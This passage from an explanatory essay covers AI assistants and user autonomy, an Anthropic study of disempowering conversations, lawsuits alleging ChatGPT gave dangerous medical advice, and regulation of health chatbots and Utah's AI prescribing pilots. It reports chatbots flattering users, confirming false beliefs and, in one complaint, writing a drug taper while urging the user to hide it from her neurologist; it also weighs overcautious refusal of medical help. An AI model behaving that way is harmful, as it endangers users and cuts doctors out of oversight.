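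The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, calls it a familiar idea that competent adults have a right to autonomy. That right includes making their own decisions, so they would still need to make them even if an AI assistant could predict their choices perfectly.

### What people hand over to Claude

These cases are invented, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar patterns in 1.5 million real consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. It describes a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values.

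In one of their examples, someone who cares about a forest but is short of time has an AI write her public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates her position, she is disempowered, even though she could have written a good one herself. Conversely, someone who has GPS isn't disempowered by losing the skill of navigating by the stars. The definition therefore separates autonomy from skill. It is also broader than autonomy, since a person with false beliefs can still act on her own values.

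The researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a person's values are rarely clear from a transcript. They used one AI model to remove clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. They then used another, Claude Opus 4.5, to rate the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe and to check for signs that disempowerment had occurred.

| Type of distortion | What creates the potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
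|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms or supplies a false picture of reality | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user leaves moral judgements to the assistant | None found |
| Actions | The user leaves actions that express her values to the assistant | 0.018% |

Severe potential was rare, and was most common for beliefs, at 0.076 percent, or about one conversation in 1,300. The rate of moderate or severe potential of any type depended heavily on the subject. It was about 8 percent for relationships and lifestyle and 5 percent for healthcare and wellness, but under 1 percent for software development.

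The 5 percent is a rate of potential disempowerment, not of actual harm. According to the researchers, an ordinary visit to a doctor also has that potential, because the doctor controls the treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. The figures in the last column are closer to a rate of harm, but they are probably too low because they depend on signs such as regret within the same conversation, and someone who regrets sending a message may never tell the chatbot.

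This matters most for value judgements. A person whose values have gradually shifted may not know it, and the researchers could have missed the shift too, because they looked at each conversation separately. The empty result in the table therefore provides little evidence for or against the third premise of the argument from autonomy.

The clearest cases of delegated action involved personal messages. Some users asked Claude at every step what to write to a partner or relative, and sent its text unchanged. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Users generally asked for these scripts and verdicts and seldom pushed back against them. On the whole, people chose to hand over these decisions, which fits Kant's diagnosis better than the idea that software took control.

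Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of positive ratings than average. The share was well below average when there were signs, often expressions of regret, that users' actions or value judgements had actually been distorted, but above average when users had adopted a false belief. People seem to dislike these effects only once they notice them, so there is reason to doubt that reviewing an assistant's work is enough protection.

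In these user-rated conversations, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, even among conversations on the same subject. It is unclear whether the cause was newer models, a change in who gives feedback, or users becoming more willing to confide in Claude.

Ratings matter because developers use human preferences to train their models. The researchers had a scoring model of the kind used in this training pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts that invited a disempowering reply. Its choices were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random, so in this small test the usual training signal did little to encourage or correct disempowering answers.

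Anthropic has an obvious stake in the results. Two of the four authors work there, and its own models did the rating. Those ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale has only four levels and this measure counts "mild" as agreeing with "moderate", so the 5 and 8 percent figures are rough. The study includes some results awkward for the company, such as the rising trend. The researchers also published their instructions to the rating model, so others can apply the method to other chatbots, but outsiders can't check the conversations.

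### Whether advice changes what people want

In a 2023 study that Sharma and colleagues cite, Jakesch and colleagues had people write with a language model that favoured particular opinions. The model shifted the opinions in the finished texts, and the researchers conclude that it also affected the writers' own views. Someone who lets an assistant draft her messages may therefore come to agree with them, which makes her later approval of a draft weaker evidence that it expressed a view she already held.

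Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that a flattering chatbot made people in real conflicts with others less willing to repair the relationship. This is close to the third premise, because the advice affected what people wanted to do about someone in their lives. But a change in how someone wants to handle one quarrel is much smaller than a change in how much she values her friends, and neither experiment shows what years of delegation would do.

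Someone might accept a loss of autonomy in exchange for a better life, but the evidence that AI advice leads to one is weak so far. In a randomised trial, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that people readily followed an AI's personal advice, but that doing so had no discernible long-term benefit for their well-being.

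## Responsibility: who answers for wrong advice

Suppose Joan had rung her doctor on Friday night, and he had told her to rest a strained muscle without asking about the ache in her jaw. If she was having a heart attack, she could sue him for malpractice. A doctor owes his patients a duty of care, a legal obligation to treat them as competently as a reasonable doctor would. To win, Joan would have to show that he fell short of that standard and that this caused her injury.

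If a chatbot gives Joan the same answer, it is much less clear that anyone owed her anything. OpenAI doesn't intend its health service for diagnosis, and its terms require users to accept that "any use of outputs from our service is at your sole risk", according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. So she can get the kind of advice a doctor gives without the relationship that makes a doctor liable for it.

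Under Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a company can't use a disclaimer to escape liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. But Joan would still have to prove negligence, and she would first have to persuade a court that the company owed her a duty of care.

### Who could have prevented the error?

It is fairest to hold someone responsible for an error they could have foreseen and prevented at a reasonable cost. American judges sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

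B < PL

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the harm. The act-or-ask rule for Joan's calendar weighs the same things.

Joan knows that chatbots make mistakes, and she could have called an ambulance. But she asked the chatbot because she couldn't judge the symptom herself, so she can't be expected to spot a wrong answer. She bears more of the responsibility if she ignores a clear warning or leaves out something she knows is important.

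The developer can foresee that some people having a heart attack will blame a strained muscle, even if it can't foresee Joan's conversation in particular. It can also test how its model responds to such people. If one more question about jaw or arm pain takes each user 10 seconds and prevents one missed heart attack in 10,000 such conversations, users spend about 28 hours in total for each heart attack caught. That precaution is clearly worth taking, and only the developer can take it for all users at once.

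Joan's doctor never sees the conversation, so he can't correct it. He would share responsibility if he had read the transcript before an appointment or recommended the chatbot to her. A hospital would also share it if it offered patients the chatbot on its website, because it could have tested the tool and arranged for a nurse to take over urgent cases. On Friday night Joan is using her own account, so responsibility lies with her, the developer, or both.

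### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Three cases filed in 2026 raise these questions. The accounts below come from the plaintiffs' complaints and from press reports, and no court has established them as fact.

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in July. According to Legal Newsline's *Pastor says ChatGPT medical advice nearly killed him*, he had shared laboratory results and scans with GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model, and received detailed plans for supplements and drugs. In June 2025 he had repeated dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure. The complaint alleges that the chatbot told him he was safe, could continue a "recliner-based" recovery at home, and would have cause for serious concern only after eight to ten more episodes.

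On 13 July 2025 Winters asked about pain in his groin, and the chatbot allegedly reassured him again. Hours later he had a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block the arteries of the lungs. According to the complaint, his doctors concluded that weeks of sitting still had probably caused it.

Winters is suing for negligence and strict product liability, under which a maker is liable for a defective product even if it was careful. He also alleges invasion of privacy and unfair competition. He is seeking damages and a court order that could suspend OpenAI's consumer health products until independent auditors certify them as safe. However, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health six months after his embolism, so his experience is weak evidence about the newer service.

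OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. He called it misguided to blame chatbots alone for what goes wrong in a person's own care. That leaves room for shared blame, and California juries can divide fault between the two sides. If the allegations are true, ChatGPT received messages about worsening symptoms for weeks, and Winters could have seen a doctor during that time.

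The second case is that of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old Amazon engineer in Seattle who had had epilepsy since she was 14. She took 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day to prevent seizures. After learning that she would lose her job, she worried that the drug was affecting her speech in interviews. In January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about reducing her dose. GPT-4o allegedly wrote a day-by-day schedule that reduced it to zero in about 25 days. She took her last dose around 10 February and died about two days later. The medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*.

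Her parents sued on 27 October for negligence, defective design and practising medicine without a licence. Her neurologist, Nicholas Poolos, told the New York Times that he wouldn't have considered such a taper, and that advising her to stop a drug that was working would have been malpractice.

He apparently had no chance to prevent it. The complaint alleges that the chatbot advised Wan not to mention the reduction at an appointment and praised her for refusing a blood test that could have revealed it. Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o's alleged role in woman's death* (2026) reports that The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages and counted at least 158 in which she expressed concern about the taper. Even if nobody at OpenAI could have foreseen her first question, the model could have told her to see a doctor many times after that.

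The family's lawyers also compare two rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, the public rulebook for how its models should behave. OpenAI treats the ban on reproducing copyrighted text as a firm limit that users can't override, but gives its guidance on regulated medical advice less authority. "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed," the lawyers argue in the complaint, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

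The comparison shows that OpenAI can set firm limits, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI should grant the family's request to refuse all guidance on prescriptions. That would also block questions about what to do after a missed dose or whether two drugs are safe together. A narrower rule against writing schedules for stopping a prescribed drug without the prescriber's involvement would have covered the worst of what the complaint describes.

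OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that GPT-4o, which it removed from the consumer app on 13 February, is no longer available and that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent help. The changes may protect later users, but they don't settle whether the model was defective when Wan used it. The family will also have to show that the taper caused her death, since people with epilepsy sometimes die this way while taking their medication. A post-mortem test supports their claim, as it found her medication at about one fifth of the lowest level usually considered effective.

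The third case is Iowa's, which Attorney General Brenna Bird announced on 14 October. Seven other states filed their own suits. Iowa's petition mostly concerns children and self-harm, but it also alleges that ChatGPT gave false medical advice without proper warnings. It cites parents who say their teenage son died after taking a combination of drugs that the chatbot had told him was safe, according to HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026).

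Iowa is suing OpenAI under the state's Consumer Fraud Act, so the case depends heavily on what the company told the public about safety. What the company said is probably easier to prove than the cause of one person's death. OpenAI didn't immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

No ruling on the substance of any of the three suits had emerged by the start of December, and none may come if the parties settle. In January 2026, families in four states settled five lawsuits over teenagers' conversations with chatbots, according to Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026). Licensing law may provide another route, since Pennsylvania's medical board filed a complaint in May that the firm describes as the first action of its kind.

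### Information, wellness product or medical device

Regulators could check a health chatbot before it harms anyone, but only if the law counts it as a medical device. In the United States, that depends on whether its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges intent partly from advertising and other public statements, so a disclaimer alone isn't enough to exempt the chatbot.

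The FDA revised two relevant guidance documents in January 2026. One covers low-risk general wellness products, such as sleep and fitness trackers, which the agency mostly does not regulate. Even a wearable that estimates blood pressure can now qualify if its maker offers the estimate only for wellness. Apple's hypertension alert, by contrast, needed clearance because it warns of a possible disease.

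The other document covers decision-support software. Congress exempted some programs from device regulation if they give recommendations to health professionals who can review the basis for each one. A program that suggests a diagnosis to Joan's doctor may be exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover programs that make the same suggestion to patients like Joan. This distinction makes sense because Joan is less able than her doctor to check the suggestion.

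In practice, the difference may give her little protection. Under a separate policy on medical apps, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against simple symptom checkers that work from a checklist. A chatbot does much more than that, but its maker can argue that it only provides information. In August the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. A draft Senate bill, the PATIENT AI Act, would specify which health AI products the agency oversees, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026).

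The EU and Britain also rely on the maker's intended purpose to decide whether software is a medical device. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, general-purpose software is not a device, even if people use it in healthcare, and neither is lifestyle software. But software intended to inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an outside assessment before sale. Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 likewise cover software intended for diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. A company that sells a symptom checker for triage may face stricter rules than one whose general chatbot answers the same questions for far more people.

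The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly counts software as a product. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, and the maker can't use its terms to exclude its liability under the directive.

However, the directive doesn't treat information itself as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product. OpenAI could argue that a wrong answer is like the column. The better view is probably that a dangerous answer can reveal a defect in the software, because producing answers is what the software does, but the courts haven't decided this yet.

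### Who protects uploaded records

Joan's clinic must follow HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records. Mondaq's *Testing The Boundaries Of Artificial Intelligence In Care Delivery* explains that HIPAA binds "covered entities", such as clinics and insurers, and "business associates", who handle records for them. When Joan connects her own records to ChatGPT, OpenAI is working for her, not for the clinic, so HIPAA generally doesn't protect OpenAI's copy.

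She still has some protection. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises, and many health apps must tell users about a data breach. Some states, including Washington, have their own consumer health data laws. But these rules leave OpenAI much freer than a clinic to decide what it promises, and in 2026 it narrowed its promise not to train on health conversations. In July a Senate committee unanimously advanced the Health Information Privacy Reform Act, which is meant to protect health data that HIPAA doesn't cover.

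In the EU and Britain, data protection law covers health data no matter who holds it. A company usually needs explicit consent to use such data, and people can ask the company to erase it. A user in Germany may therefore have a legal right to have a single health detail her dot has kept erased, even though the product only lets her delete the whole agent.

### Utah's AI prescriptions

Utah lets an AI system renew prescriptions, which goes further than giving advice. It does this through a "sandbox", which lets the state suspend particular rules for one company for a limited time. The company running the system, Doctronic, charges $4 to renew any of about 190 medicines for conditions such as high blood pressure, asthma and diabetes. Patients answer questions about symptoms, side effects and other drugs, and the system either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a physician.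 It can't start a drug or change a dose, and the list excludes controlled substances and injections.

Physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes out and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a post on a blog about AI in medicine. In *The Chatbot Will See You Now* (2026), Zinsmaster describes the later checks as a random sample of about 10 percent.

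TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the first five months of results. For 100 requests, its percentages work out as follows:

| What the AI did | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 66 | 6 (wanted more information) |
| Passed the request to a physician | 19 | 9 (considered this too cautious) |

The 6 renewals in the top row matter most for safety because the AI would have sent them if it had worked alone. A 10 percent sample would miss most of them and catch the rest only after the patient could have collected the medicine. Nobody knows how many would have caused harm, since a new blood test requested by a physician may show nothing wrong. The physicians also relied on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily have missed a problem it hadn't asked about.

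Doctronic claims 97 percent agreement with doctors and no adverse events. But the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests made between January and September. Even if none of those patients was harmed, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 1 in 200.

In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot, partly because renewing a prescription can require reassessing doses, side effects and interactions. The state continued the pilot but later removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms. Utah can waive only its own rules, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

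In October the state approved three more pilots. In one, an app from Nolla Health diagnoses acne and prescribes creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that physicians check prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and afterwards for the next 400, then check at least 10 percent each month.

Patients in these pilots keep their right to sue, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Companies must insure themselves or carry malpractice cover, and they can't broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. Every prescription carries a physician's name, which gives patients somebody to hold responsible, but once the AI works alone, that physician may never have seen the request. Michelle Mello of Stanford University found Doctronic's contract unclear about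 who is accountable if an error injures a patient.

On 24 November the same office published a draft bill for 2027 that would answer this more directly. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that if a system acts before a clinician reviews the case, whoever controls it would be liable for malpractice as a healthcare provider, including the developer and anyone else with the practical ability to configure or disable it. A patient could recover the full amount from any of them. This is more sensible than holding a physician responsible for a prescription they signed but never saw, because the people who control the system are best placed to prevent an error.

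The draft also defines "meaningful review" as a licensed clinician, with the authority to reject the output, evaluating each output for the individual patient before it reaches that patient. Checking a sample of outputs doesn't count, and neither does review by a clinician with too little time or information. Doctronic's later checks would not qualify. Systems without meaningful review could operate only under a sandbox agreement, which could not waive malpractice liability.

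If a clinician followed wrong AI advice and nothing in the system could reasonably have revealed the error, the law would presume that the clinician had met the standard of care. A patient could overturn this presumption by showing that a reasonable clinician would have noticed the error.

Doctors may still feel pressure to agree with the AI. In a Brown University experiment, 652 adults judged a case in which a radiologist had missed a bleed in the brain. When no AI was involved, 56.3 percent sided with the patient, but 72.9 percent did so if an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had overruled it. The share fell to 48.8 percent when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. Publishing an AI's error rates could therefore make it legally safer for doctors to disagree with it.

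A rival proposal would license the company itself. Under the Cicero Institute's model law, an AI service would have a provider–patient relationship with any patient it treats who relies on it, which would close much of the gap in the duty of care. But if the state didn't decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions in 2026, but neither passed.

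### Testing, reporting, audits and liability

Bean and colleagues recommend testing health chatbots with real users before release, and their Oxford trial of about 1,300 people found failures that other tests had missed. But a trial of that size can reliably find only common failures. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice to one user in 100,000, such a trial has about a 1 percent chance of revealing it. Among the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week, the same rate would affect 3,000.

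Rare errors like these need incident reporting. Utah's HB 286 would have required large AI developers to report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but it died in the state Senate after the White House opposed it. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing such duties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Developers also can't report incidents they don't know about. In the bromide case, the patient's doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, so a useful system would let doctors file reports and patients attach their chats.

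Independent audits would make it harder for companies to grade themselves. Under Senator Maria Cantwell's proposed framework, developers shouldn't release the AI models it covers until an independent audit confirms that they meet safety standards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026). The dispute over ChatGPT Health's triage shows how much an audit's result can depend on how the auditor asks the questions. An audit also becomes outdated when the company changes the model, so each major update would require at least a partial re-audit.

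Only liability compensates the person who was hurt. It also gives companies a reason to look for errors beyond those they are required to test for. But it comes after the harm, and someone who waited a week to see a doctor on a chatbot's advice may struggle to prove that going sooner would have prevented it. Incident reports and stored conversations would make such cases easier to decide, so liability works better alongside the other measures than in place of them.

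Strict rules could also take help away from people who have no other source of it. When announcing Iowa's suit, Bird said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the technology's benefits, and she rejected that view. Neither position shows how much safety a rule adds or how many people lose access because of it.

In the earlier invented example, 60 percent of people with an emergency would have sought care anyway, and obeying an assistant with 80 percent sensitivity got 4 more out of 20 to hospital in time. Suppose a new rule raises its sensitivity to 90 percent but leads the company to withdraw the service from a share x of users. The gain is then

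20 × (0.9 − 0.6) × (1 − x) = 6(1 − x).

The safer assistant would do more good than the one it replaced only if fewer than a third of users lost access. If half lost access, the gain would fall to 3, compared with 4 for the old assistant.

How much people would lose from a ban on AI medical advice also depends on what it forbids. A ban on all medical answers would take away explanations of blood tests and warnings to go to hospital. People would lose much less if the ban covered only schedules for stopping seizure drugs, because nearly everyone who takes these drugs has had a prescriber to ask, although some can no longer afford the appointment. Utah's AI office is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, which is why it has approved acne creams but no controlled substances.
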